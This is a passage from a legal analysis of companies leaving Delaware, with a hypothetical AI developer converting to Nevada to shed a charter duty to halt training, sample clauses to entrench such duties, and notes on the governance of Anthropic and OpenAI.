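Lost voting rights raise a similar difficulty. Zurn wrote in *Edgio* that Delaware courts have consistently treated the harm from entrenching measures as irreparable because it "evades economic valuation". A stockholder who loses a board seat or a veto over the controller's plans can cite this to argue that damages are inadequate. Two years after refusing to stop Tripadvisor's move, Laster blocked Cloudflare's plan to preserve its founders' control.

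*Maffei* also indirectly helps plaintiffs who seek an injunction. The Delaware Supreme Court doubted that judges could put a price on the difference between two states' legal systems, and it used that doubt as a reason for lenient review. But if a plaintiff in another case overcomes the business judgment rule, the difficulty of pricing the loss is a reason to grant an injunction. Defendants would then have to argue that money could make up for a loss they also say is too uncertain to measure.

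### After the move takes effect

Undoing a completed move would be much harder than delaying one. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the order canceling Musk's 2018 pay plan and reinstated it (Sherman and Neely, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk's 2018 Equity Award*). The court reasoned that cancellation could not put both sides back where they had started, because Musk had already done the work. A company that has spent two years in Texas will have issued shares, borrowed money and elected directors under its new charter, and a judge would hesitate to undo all that.

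The departing company's agreement to accept service in Delaware also covers obligations arising from the conversion itself. This gives plaintiffs a way to serve the company, but Tesla had to give the same agreement and still got the three suits dismissed.

Stockholders who choose appraisal can bring a separate proceeding in the Court of Chancery. Unless the court orders otherwise for good cause, the company owes interest on the value of their shares at five percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, compounded quarterly. The interest makes a slow case more expensive for the company, but appraisal does not restore the old charter.

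### When a challenger must act

Tesla completed its move 57 days after announcing it. The Trade Desk completed its move 56 days after board approval and one day after its stockholder meeting. A challenger can therefore expect about eight weeks at most to act before a move is complete, and perhaps only the 20 days' notice that the statute guarantees.

| Time | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before any announcement | File claims about past conduct that are ready, since a later suit is more exposed to a new forum clause |
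| When the company announces the move | Compare the two charters and sets of bylaws, including the forum clauses, and demand company records |
| Well before the stockholder vote | Sue over the required vote, misleading disclosures or lost charter rights, and ask for a fast hearing or an agreed delay |
| By the time of the vote | Deliver any written appraisal demand, and do not vote in favor |
| Within 10 days after the conversion | Expect the company to notify those who demanded appraisal that the move has taken effect |
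| Within 60 days after it | Withdraw an appraisal demand, if the new shares now look preferable |
| Within 120 days after it | File the appraisal petition, or the right ends |
| Within about three years of the wrong | Sue for damages, since Delaware courts generally apply a three-year limit to breaches of fiduciary duty |

Stockholders should pursue records demands and lawsuits at the same time where possible, because an inspection dispute as long as Scarantino's would leave no time for an injunction.

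A suit in the wrong state can also use up the three years. The Tesla suits had been pending for about 22 months when David dismissed them, and a plaintiff who refiles in Texas may have to argue about whether that time counts. A stockholder can reduce this risk with a tolling agreement, in which the defendants promise not to count the time spent disputing the forum.

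## Testing an AI developer's move away from a duty to stop

A duty to stop is a hard test for the law on leaving Delaware because that law mostly protects stockholders from directors and controllers, while the duty mostly protects people who own no stock. No reported decision concerns a company that moved to escape such a duty, and the case that follows is hypothetical.

Larkfield AI is a hypothetical Delaware public benefit corporation, founded in 2023 and still private. If an outside evaluator finds that one of its models can attack a power grid without human help, the charter requires Larkfield to suspend training and deployment of that model until the evaluator withdraws the finding. The company can amend or repeal this clause only with 75% of the votes and the consent of a safety trust. The trust holds one share of a special class, which gives it this consent right but no other vote.

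Two founders run Larkfield and have agreed to vote together. They hold 40% of the votes, investors hold 45%, and staff hold 15%. Every ordinary share has one vote. The board has seven members: the two founders, two partners in funds that own Larkfield stock, and three independent directors.

The board proposes to convert Larkfield into a Nevada corporation. The new charter keeps the company's stated public benefit but omits the stop duty and the trust's consent right. It also requires stockholders to sue in Nevada.

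### The vote and the court

Larkfield's clause covers only amendment and repeal, so after *Gunderson* the conversion needs an ordinary majority and the trust has no say.

| Who supports the change | Share of votes | Enough to convert? | Enough to amend, if the trust consents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 55% | Yes | No |
| Investors and staff | 60% | Yes | No |
| Founders and investors | 85% | Yes | Yes |
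| Any one group alone | 45% at most | No | No |

Under the 75% rule, either the founders or the investors could block an amendment, and the trust could block one that both wanted. A conversion avoids all three vetoes, and the founders need only a little more than a sixth of the other votes to approve it.

Larkfield's status as a public benefit corporation does not raise the threshold. The 2017 version of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* had a section on special votes and appraisal rights for certain amendments and mergers, but the current version does not.

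If the clause had also named conversions, the trust's refusal would probably have ended the matter. In the MobileToys case, published on FindLaw, a board had sold preferred stock that the charter did not authorize. The stock was invalid even though some of the people in the dispute had supported issuing it. By analogy, a conversion made without a consent that the charter requires should also be invalid, however good the directors' reasons.

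Delaware is the best place to sue in every version of the case. Delaware law governs the decision to convert, but after the Tesla ruling, a Nevada forum clause might send even a pending suit to Nevada once the move is complete. A challenger should therefore sue as soon as Larkfield announces its plan, and ask for a fast hearing or an agreement to delay the move.

### A gain that every share receives

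The first version takes place on a clear day. No model is close to triggering the duty, nobody has sued or threatened to, and the directors say that the clause makes it harder to raise money.

Removing the duty could still be worth a lot. Suppose Larkfield is worth $40 billion with the duty in place, the evaluator has a 20% chance of someday making its finding, and the resulting halt would cost the company $10 billion. Without the duty, Larkfield would carry on after such a finding, with a 5% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $400 billion of damage to other people, who would get no compensation.

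Stockholders save $2 billion on average by avoiding the halt (20% of $10 billion). They also take on a 1% chance of losing the whole company, which costs them $0.4 billion on average. Their net gain is $1.6 billion, or 4% per share.

| Group | Average gain or loss from removing the duty |
|---|---|
| Founders | +$640 million |
| Investors | +$720 million |
| Staff | +$240 million |
| Everyone else | −$4 billion |

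Removing the duty to stop benefits everyone with an ordinary vote and harms only people who have no vote, because stockholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. For stockholders, halting is worth its $10 billion cost only if the chance of disaster is above 25%. Counting everyone's losses, halting is worth the cost once the chance is above about 2.3% ($10 billion divided by $440 billion). The duty matters most when the chance is between those two figures, where stockholders would rather continue and everyone else would rather they stopped.

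With different numbers, the duty could benefit stockholders, for example by attracting cautious customers. Removing it would then lower the value of every share, but it would still affect each share equally.

The central difficulty is that entire fairness depends on a non-ratable benefit, and here there is none. The founders' $640 million is the same 4% that an engineer with a hundred shares receives. Under section 365(c), a director's stock does not by itself create a conflict over how to balance the interests in a public benefit corporation, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. So a court that asks who gained at whose expense finds no conflict among the stockholders and applies the business judgment rule.

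Some stockholders do lose when outsiders lose. A pension fund that owns 0.5% of Larkfield and 0.5% of everything that a disaster would damage might, for example, gain $8 million on its Larkfield shares and lose $20 million elsewhere. The plaintiff in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* wanted directors to manage for investors like this. Morris James (2024) explains that Delaware instead follows a "single-firm model", in which directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation. The $20 million loss therefore doesn't count as an injury to the fund as a Larkfield stockholder, although the fund can vote against the move because of it.

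CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) described that outcome as hardly surprising, but raised the concern that the opinion's broad wording cast doubt on whether boards may choose to protect outsiders. That doubt doesn't extend to directors of a public benefit corporation, because the statute requires them to consider outsiders.

Larkfield is private, so stockholders who object have appraisal rights, but the valuation excludes any gain from the conversion. An investor with 1% of the company would receive about $400 million for shares that would be worth $416 million after the move. Dissenting on principle would cost that investor $16 million plus legal fees, and it would not preserve the duty to stop.

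### The duty to balance interests

Section 365(a) requires Larkfield's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter, so they cannot simply maximize the share price. People living near a power grid seem to be among those materially affected, and a board that gave their safety no weight would not meet this requirement.

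The next subsection, section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, makes this duty much weaker in court. A director who has no personal stake and makes an informed decision satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that no court had ruled directly on these duties until July 29, 2026.

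That decision was *Drakes Landing*, and its facts favored the plaintiffs. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, needed cash urgently in early 2025. Two funds that already owned about 25% of its stock offered a loan, on terms that would also convert their existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 a share investors had paid in 2021. The deal would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock asked for a vote, but a special committee approved the deal without one.

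The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained mainly that its banker had not searched hard enough for a better offer. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook pointed out that this complaint concerned only the stockholders' financial interests. To show that the directors were uninformed, the plaintiffs had to allege facts about all three interests that the directors must balance. They had not asked for the company's records, so they had no evidence that the committee ignored the other two.

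Larkfield's challengers could do better on this point, because their main complaint would concern the interests of outsiders. If the minutes showed an hour of discussion on valuation and none on safety, the challengers could plausibly argue that the board was uninformed. But a careful board can easily avoid this problem by commissioning a safety report and discussing it at a meeting, and it can then drop the duty anyway. Simmerman and colleagues expect a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose to have significant protection.

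Cook read the last condition, about ordinary, sound judgment, as a test for waste. For an exchange to be waste, the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower got a loan, so the claim failed. Larkfield would get the freedom to keep training, which is clearly worth something to it.

A challenger could argue that the waste test suits a financing but not a decision about public safety. The test in section 365(b) is whether any sensible person would approve the decision, and a decision can be reckless toward the public even if the company profits from it. That reading fits the statute's words fairly well, but it would help a challenger only in extreme cases, because sensible people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against the benefits of a new model.

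*Drakes Landing* also limits claims against people who encouraged the directors. Section 365(b) deems the directors to have satisfied their duties, so no one else can be liable for aiding a breach. If investors pressed Larkfield's board to drop the duty to stop and the board qualified for this protection, an aiding claim against the investors would fail. But the section covers only directors, so it should not protect the founders for what they do as controlling stockholders.

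### Who may enforce the balance

The people the stop duty protects cannot sue under section 365. Directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. A town near the grid could still bring an ordinary injury claim after a disaster, but it cannot ask the Court of Chancery beforehand to make Larkfield's directors balance the town's interests properly.

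Stockholders can sue, but section 367 requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Larkfield is private, so its stockholders would need $800 million of stock.

Stockholders cannot avoid the ownership minimum by relabeling their claim, because the current section covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement. The older text, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only suits on the company's behalf.

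Larkfield's staff could meet the minimum if holders of about 13% of the staff's shares joined together. They would be suing their employer to make their own shares less valuable. Some AI researchers might well do that, but it would be hard to count on. The safety trust has the clearest reason to sue, but it owns only one share.

### The trust's lost veto

The trust has a separate complaint because the conversion takes away a consent right that only the trust holds. The 2% minimum should not apply, since the trust would be defending its own right, but no court has decided that question.

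The trust would still struggle to get entire fairness review, which depends on what a fiduciary gains. Together, the founders and investors can now make changes that the trust could previously veto. But the founders also lose the power that their 40% gave them under the old charter to block any amendment of the stop duty. A court could reasonably find that the founders got no clear advantage over other stockholders.

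Enhanced scrutiny would suit the trust better, since Larkfield can move to Nevada without removing anyone's veto. But the *Coster* test concerns contests for control, and the trust's veto does not affect who runs the company. The trust could also cite *Sears Hometown* to challenge the founders' own votes. The founders might still win, as Lampert did, if they sincerely believed that the duty to stop would ruin the company.

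If a court accepted either argument, the trust would have a good case for an injunction. Its single share has almost no financial value, so damages would be close to zero, and *Edgio* supports treating the loss of the veto as irreparable.

All of this assumes the trust is a stockholder. If the charter named the trust but gave it no stock, the directors would probably owe it no fiduciary duty, and it would need to show that it could enforce the charter or some other agreement as a contract.

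### When tests suggest that the trigger is near

In the second version, Larkfield's own engineers find in March that a new model can complete nearly every step of an attack on a power grid. The outside evaluator will test the model in May. The board approves the conversion a week after seeing the engineers' results and schedules the stockholder vote for April.

This looks like an attempt to escape the duty just before it applies. But the clear-day test depends on whether there is a lawsuit or a planned transaction, and a training run is not obviously a "transaction" in the sense the Delaware Supreme Court used in *Maffei*. Even if it were, the challenger would have to show a material benefit that other stockholders do not share. The timing shows why the company is moving, but all stockholders have the same financial reason to want the move.

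The engineers' results matter more for disclosure, because Larkfield must tell its stockholders the important facts before they vote, and the results are surely among them. The results also matter under section 365(b), since directors who never saw them could hardly claim to be informed about the danger to outsiders.

Poor disclosure may not make the directors liable, though. In an August 2026 ruling on a merger, a Delaware court held that the approvals did not protect the deal at that stage because the company had allegedly misinformed its stockholders. But the court dismissed the claims against the disinterested directors, leaving claims against only two conflicted people. A Larkfield stockholder who waited and then sued for damages could easily get the same result.

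A better request would be an order postponing the vote until the company discloses the results. A six-week delay could be decisive, because the evaluator might make its finding before Larkfield leaves Delaware.

Full disclosure could also increase support for the move by giving self-interested investors a stronger reason to vote yes. If the finding is now almost certain, avoiding the halt saves stockholders nearly the full $10 billion, while a 5% chance of losing the company costs them about $2 billion. Their net gain rises from $1.6 billion to about $8 billion, and the average loss to everyone else rises from $4 billion to $20 billion.

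Courts can still restrain a lawful step taken for an inequitable purpose, though the challenger may have to prove that purpose. In a 2026 case in the Delaware courts, a chief executive failed to prove it when challenging his dismissal, which nobody disputed was legally valid.

The best evidence against Larkfield would be an effort by the board to keep the evaluator away. If the board postponed the May test until after the conversion, the directors would struggle to explain the move as a decision about taxes or fundraising. A judge applying equity might then infer that they acted in bad faith to defeat a charter term they expected to bind them. The directors would answer that a company may lawfully change its charter before a duty falls due.

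### When the trigger is met and training continues

In the third version, the evaluator makes its finding on June 1. The directors read it and let training continue. On June 20 they approve the conversion, which will take effect in August. They are now breaching the charter, and the case against them is much stronger.

According to Open Casebook, directors act in bad faith if they intentionally fail to act "in the face of a known duty to act", even if they have no financial conflict. Larkfield's directors fit that description closely because they know what the charter requires and are choosing not to do it.

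The closest decided case is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Garfield v. Allen* (2022). The directors of ODP Corporation had given their chief executive more stock than a stockholder-approved plan allowed. A stockholder pointed this out in a letter to the board, which did not correct it. Vice Chancellor Laster let the claim against the directors proceed. Morris James' *Chancery Permits Novel Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim Against Directors Who Refused* traces the ruling to an established principle that consciously failing to act is equivalent to acting.

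The Larkfield claim seems at least as strong as the one in *Garfield* on what the directors knew, because an evaluator's formal finding is at least as clear a warning as a stockholder's letter. A charter also ranks above a stock plan. But *Garfield* was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the court accepted the theory "with admitted trepidation", according to *Chancery Court Accepts “Novel Theory” of Liability for Directors* (Weinstein, Luftglass and colleagues, 2022). ODP's chief executive had also received the extra stock, whereas nobody at Larkfield gets a special payment.

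#### Defenses under section 365

Section 365(b) should not protect Larkfield's directors, even if they were informed, had no personal stake and made a choice that some sensible people would support. The section applies to decisions "implicating the balance requirement", and the directors had nothing to balance because the charter's stop duty had already settled what the company must do once the evaluator made its finding.

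They might also cite section 365(c), which provides that when directors have no conflict, a failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith for exculpation or indemnification unless the charter says otherwise. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook suggested that this could defeat a bad-faith claim even against directors who did no balancing at all. But the claim against Larkfield's directors would be for breaching the stop clause, not for failing to balance, so neither section 365(c) nor the 2% minimum in section 367 should apply. Both conclusions are inferences from the wording of the statute.

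#### A breach that makes money

The remedy is more difficult. Uebler (2020), writing about directors' duty to obey the law, assumes that breaking the law is sometimes the most profitable choice. Uebler argues that courts should presume bad faith from a knowing violation, but award the company money only if the damage exceeds the related gains.

If courts treated a breach of the charter the same way, Larkfield's directors might owe nothing. Suppose training through the summer adds $3 billion to the company's value and costs it $200 million in lost contracts. The company is $2.8 billion better off, so it has no net loss to recover.

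A stockholder should therefore ask the court to order a halt while Larkfield is still a Delaware corporation. The directors could not easily argue that obeying their own charter was an unfair burden. If the court granted the order before August, it might also postpone the conversion to keep the company from avoiding the order by moving.

#### What happens to the duty after the move

Section 266(e) of the Delaware Code would preserve liability for breaches between June and August despite the conversion. Larkfield's duty to stop training after August is less certain. The halt was already due on June 1, so stockholders could argue that the company "incurred" the obligation before converting. That argument would be stronger if the charter required a halt of fixed length, such as 90 days, because that resembles a debt. An open-ended halt looks more like an ordinary charter term, which a conversion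 can replace.

The breach also creates the conflict of interest that was missing before. Directors who knowingly broke the charter face personal claims, and a move to Nevada might make those claims harder to bring. If that is a material benefit to at least half the board, entire fairness could apply, as it did in *Riverstone*. But the merger in *Riverstone* eliminated the claims, while section 266(e) preserves these under Delaware law. If the breach was profitable, the directors may also face little in damages and so benefit less from avoiding the claims, so a court could go either way on whether entire fairness applies.

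If Larkfield wanted a committee to approve the move, it should choose directors who had objected to continuing. If all seven directors had gone along with the breach, an informed vote of the disinterested stockholders would be safer.

### When the founders gain something extra

In the fourth version, the founders hold stock awards worth $900 million that vest only if Larkfield releases its next model by the end of 2027. They would lose the awards if a long halt delayed the release past that date. Nobody else has a similar deal, so removing the duty to stop gives the founders a benefit that other stockholders do not share.

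The ordinary rules work well here. The founders have agreed to vote together, hold more than a third of the votes and run the company, so they are probably a control group under section 144. The awards are large enough to matter even to rich people. Without valid approval, the founders would have to prove the move was fair.

It can be hard to tell whether a director's gain is extra or shared with other stockholders. Suppose a director holds options to buy shares at $95 when they are worth $100. If the share price rises 4%, the profit on each option rises 80%, from $5 to $9, but the director still gains only $4 per share, the same as everyone else. A court would probably treat ordinary options like stock, and treat an award that depends on releasing a particular model as a conflict.

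Larkfield can avoid a fairness trial by getting either of two approvals. Its three independent directors could form a committee with the power to reject the move, or the company could make the move conditional on a vote of the disinterested stockholders. The investors have 45 of the 60 votes that the founders do not hold, so they could approve the move even if all the staff voted no.

The investors also gain $720 million from removing the duty. Under Section 144, they still count as disinterested because they get only their proportional share. The approval protects stockholders from the founders, as the legislature intended, but it does not protect outsiders, because the people voting profit from the risk that outsiders bear.

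Entire fairness has the same limit. A court would ask whether the other stockholders received at least the equivalent of what they had before, and their shares would be worth 4% more. The founders might still lose on process, for instance if they had hidden the awards from the committee. The court could then block the move or make them give up the $900 million.

But if the founders gave up the awards, they could propose the same conversion again. The facts would then match the first version of the case, and the business judgment rule would probably apply.

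### How much of this courts have decided

The conclusions about the vote and the lenient review of directors' balancing are the firmest, though each depends on one trial court ruling (*Gunderson* and *Drakes Landing*, respectively). The Delaware Supreme Court decided that a controller's non-ratable benefit triggers entire fairness review, and the legislature decided which approvals avoid that review. How all these rules apply to a duty to stop is inference.

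| Version | Likely standard for the move | Approvals beyond the majority vote | Most useful remedy | Least certain point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger in sight | Business judgment rule | None | An injunction protecting the trust's veto | Whether losing the veto leads to stricter review |
| Trigger near | Business judgment rule, unless the challenger proves bad faith | None, but stockholders need the test results | A delay of the vote | Whether avoiding a duty before it falls due is inequitable |
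| Trigger met, training continues | Entire fairness if at least half the board gains material protection | A committee of directors who opposed the breach, or a disinterested vote | An order to halt before the move | Whether the duty to halt outlasts the conversion |
| Founders gain something extra | Entire fairness without a valid approval | A committee or a disinterested vote | An injunction, or loss of the founders' extra gain | Whether a court would restore the duty as well |

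## Writing a duty to stop that a move cannot remove

Larkfield could shed its duty to stop because its charter protected the clause only against amendment and repeal. The main ways to close that gap, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a supermajority vote on every kind of exit, a veto for one particular holder, a condition on any move, and a contract outside the charter. A company can use all four at once.

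None of them helps much if the duty is vague. A judge can order a company to suspend training within 24 hours of a written finding by a named evaluator, but can't easily order it to develop AI responsibly, because reasonable people disagree about what that means. The sample clauses below assume that Article V of the charter contains a precise duty to stop and that Article VI protects it.

### A supermajority vote on every exit

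> Without the approval of 75% of the outstanding voting power, the corporation shall not amend or repeal Article V or VI, merge, convert, transfer or domesticate to another jurisdiction, or sell or exclusively license its frontier models or substantially all of its assets.

Each item in the list blocks a different way to escape the duty, and after *Gunderson* a drafter should assume that naming one doesn't cover the others. The clause mentions models because a developer's most valuable property may be a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company could license that file to an affiliate that has no duty to stop and still keep most of its other assets.

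The voting stockholders hold this protection collectively, so no single minority holder can waive it. Under section 242(b)(4) of the statute, an amendment deleting the 75% requirement also needs a 75% vote. A court should block a conversion that lacks a 75% vote, or treat it as invalid.

How hard the requirement is to meet depends on who owns the stock and how many of them vote.

| Approval required, as a share of all votes | Stake that can block alone | Yes votes needed if holders of 80% of the votes take part |
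|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% | Just over 62.5% |
| Two thirds | Just over 33% | 83% |
| 75% | Just over 25% | 94% |
| 80% | Just over 20% | 100% |
| 90% | Just over 10% | Impossible |

A 75% requirement is therefore close to a ban at a company with thousands of small stockholders, but a few large holders who agree can meet it easily. The clause also does little to protect outsiders if every stockholder would profit from removing the duty, because a higher threshold only requires more votes from the people who profit.

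### A veto for a safety trust

> No change to Article V or VI or to the Safety Share, whether by amendment, merger, conversion, transfer, asset sale or otherwise, shall take effect without the written consent of the holder of the Safety Share. That holder may enforce Article V in court.

This clause gives the veto to someone who doesn't profit from removing the duty, such as a nonprofit trust that owns a single share with no right to dividends. The words "merger, conversion … or otherwise" follow the formula that the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed in *Avatex*. The veto only prevents changes to the duty, so the second sentence gives the trust a clear right to sue if the company keeps the clause but ignores it.

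The trust can waive the veto by signing a consent, but the other stockholders can't remove the veto by amendment because the clause also protects the share itself. If the charter authorized a hundred Safety Shares, however, the board could, for example, issue the other 99 to a friendly holder, who could then outvote the trust within its own class. The charter should therefore authorize only one such share and forbid the company to redeem it.

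The trust's rules need the same attention, because its veto offers little protection if the company's stockholders can dissolve the trust or if the founders choose its trustees. The trust also needs money for lawyers, which the company could promise to pay in advance.

A court would probably enforce this veto with an injunction, for the reasons that applied to the trust in Larkfield's case. The trust would no longer have to show that the directors had acted unfairly, only that the company lacked a required consent. A trust with one share and no power to choose most of the board falls outside section 144's definition of a controller, so it could probably refuse consent without having to explain its decision to the other stockholders.

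### A condition on every move

> The corporation shall not convert into, merge into, or transfer a frontier model to another entity unless that entity's governing document contains Articles V and VI in the same words and gives the same holders the same rights to enforce them.

Under this clause, the company can still move to Texas for lower taxes or more lenient liability rules, as long as the duty to stop moves with it. The clause is therefore easier to defend than a ban on leaving Delaware. It also gives a judge the simple task of comparing two documents.

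Delaware law appears to permit such a condition, though no leading Delaware case has tested a clause like this one. The rule for older companies in section 266(k) refers to charter provisions that restrict, condition or prohibit a merger, so the legislature evidently expected charters to contain them. A condition on a conversion is probably no different.

No particular person holds this protection. It applies automatically, and a stockholder could sue to enforce it. But if an ordinary majority can delete the condition, the company can convert without it soon afterward. Deleting the condition must therefore require the 75% vote and be subject to the trust's veto.

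The duty to stop must also survive a second move. The sample clause requires the new charter to repeat Article VI as well as Article V, so the company can't move to Nevada with the duty intact and then convert again without it. Judges elsewhere could still read the same words differently, so a careful drafter would also require a written opinion from lawyers in the new state that the trust can enforce its rights there.

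### A contract outside the charter

> The Company shall suspend training and deployment of a Covered Model within 24 hours of a Finding. This promise binds the Company and its successors under any charter and the law of any state. The Company shall not transfer a Covered Model to anyone who has not signed this agreement. The Trust may obtain an order of specific performance.

A conversion leaves the company's contracts in force, and stockholders can't amend a contract by voting on a new charter, so a contract is the hardest of these protections to remove by moving. The other party could be a safety trust, a large customer, an insurer or a government.

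A contract is also the easiest protection to give up quietly, because the company and the trust could cancel it in an afternoon without telling anyone. The agreement should say that no waiver takes effect until a set period, such as 60 days, after the company publishes it. It should also give a second organization the right to enforce the agreement.

The reference to specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promises, matters because without such an order the company might keep training and pay the trust trivial damages. Delaware judges usually respect an agreement that money would be an inadequate remedy, but they aren't bound by it. Bankruptcy is another risk, because a bankrupt company can often reject a continuing contract and leave the other party with only a claim for damages.

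#### What *Moelis* means for contracts that restrict a board

A company that signs a stop contract gives up some of its directors' freedom to decide. Section 141(a) of the Delaware statute gives the board the power to manage the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. For two years it was unclear how far a private agreement could limit that power.

The leading dispute concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. As Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) explains, an agreement required the board to get consent from the bank's founder, Ken Moelis, before taking various actions. A pension fund that owned stock challenged the agreement about nine years after the company signed it. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery held that the consent provisions were void because they conflicted with section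 141(a).

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on January 20, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, the court held that the provisions were at most voidable, because the company could lawfully have adopted the same terms by amending its charter. A voidable act stands unless someone challenges it in time, while a void act has no legal effect no matter how late the challenge comes. The fund had therefore lost its claim through laches, which bars claims brought after unreasonable delay.

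Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court did not uphold the agreement on its merits. But Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make it harder for stockholders to attack such agreements as invalid on their face. A stop contract should therefore become safer from challenge over time, because an investor who thinks it unlawfully restricts the directors can't put off suing until the company wants to break it.

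The legislature had already responded to the 2024 decision by adding section 122(18) to the statute, effective August 1 of that year. A company may now agree with a current or prospective stockholder to restrict its own actions or to obtain someone's consent before acting. The company must receive something in return, and the board decides how much is enough. According to Mondaq, this can include the stockholder's taking or not taking an action. For instance, a trust could promise to answer requests for consent within 30 days.

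The Delaware Supreme Court did not interpret section 122(18) in *Moelis*, so the section's limits are still uncertain. The safest course in Delaware is to put the duty to stop in the charter, where section 141(a) expressly allows limits on the board, and to repeat it in a contract with a trust that owns at least one share.

After a conversion to Nevada, the company might argue that Nevada law now governs what its directors can agree to. This argument would be stronger against a contract that told directors how to vote than against the company's promise to switch off a model, which looks more like an ordinary commercial obligation. The contract should choose Delaware law and courts, and state that both parties benefit from that choice. Otherwise the company might be able to waive it alone, as Tesla could with its confidentiality agreement.

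### Separate votes under the federal proxy rules

At a listed company, federal law may require a separate vote on a charter change that management has combined with a move. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14a-4(a)(3) requires the proxy form to identify "each separate matter" for a vote, even if the matters are related to or conditional on each other. Stockholders must be able to vote for one and against another.

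In *Greenlight Capital v. Apple* (2013), Apple put several charter amendments into a single proposal. An investor supported some of them but opposed one that would have ended the board's power to issue preferred stock without a stockholder vote. A federal court in New York blocked the combined vote.

The SEC's staff allows companies to combine matters in one vote if they are "inextricably intertwined", and to add immaterial changes to a material one. It has said that changes such as supermajority rules and limits on removing directors usually matter enough for a separate vote. Its 2015 guidance on mergers applies the same approach to material changes that the merger agreement requires in the acquiring company's charter.

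A reincorporation is a harder case because the new charter is part of the conversion. Companies commonly ask for one vote on the whole package and describe the differences in the proxy statement. That is reasonable for changes that follow automatically from the new state's law, because stockholders cannot approve a move to Nevada and reject Nevada's corporation statute. But Nevada law does not require a company to drop a stop duty. A company that dropped one would have a weak argument that doing so was inseparable from the move, although the staff's examples mostly concern stockholders' own rights, and a stop duty limits the company's conduct.

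Separate votes would give stockholders limited protection. The company can make the move conditional on approval of the other change, so stockholders who want the tax savings must still accept both. A founder with a majority of the votes can pass both proposals alone. The separate-vote rule also doesn't cover most private companies. It mainly helps by making the company ask openly whether to remove the duty and by showing how many outside stockholders agree.

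### Anthropic

Anthropic, the Delaware public benefit corporation that develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose is not a duty to stop, because it has no trigger and requires no particular action. The filing's opening summary of the governance structure doesn't mention such a duty either. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the structure left the company wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

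Three groups share control, each through its own class of stock:

- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust** holds one Class T share, which elects a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company.
- **The seven co-founders** hold one Class F share through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.
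- **Employees** hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reports that the trust chooses four directors and the other voters choose three. The board would have to approve a conversion first, and with every seat filled, approval would require the vote of at least one director chosen by the trust. The founders' 50.1% could then meet section 266's majority requirement without any votes from the public. If the charter required 75% instead, the founders would also need about half of everyone else's votes.

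The trust's power over the board is therefore its main protection against a move, and a vacancy can weaken that power. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive could break a tied board vote under the charter then in force. The three directors in the other seats could therefore have tied a vote on leaving Delaware and won it with the chief executive's tie-breaking vote. The charter was due to change again when the company went public.

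The trust may also have a veto over some changes. As loops reads the September charter, the company could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. The trust's consent might also be required to convert the whole company, depending on whether the charter protects Class T against mergers and conversions as well as amendments. Because Anthropic was founded in 2021, section 266(k) could extend any protection against mergers to conversions.

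The consent requirement may have exceptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An earlier charter had a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers. The agreement governing the trust was not public in early October, and loops suspected that it let stockholders dissolve the trust.

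The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trust time to replace directors, but it does not stop the action. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees also have no authority over daily management, so they can't order a halt themselves.

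The balance will change if the founders leave. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company, while the Class T share has no expiry date. Once the Class F share ends, a conversion would need real support from public stockholders. If someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission acquires the Class T share, the directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*), but those provisions leave them much more discretion than a duty to stop would.

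### OpenAI

OpenAI's structure includes something closer to a power to stop. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the Delaware public benefit corporation that owns OpenAI's business. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) announced in October 2025 that her office would not object to the new version.

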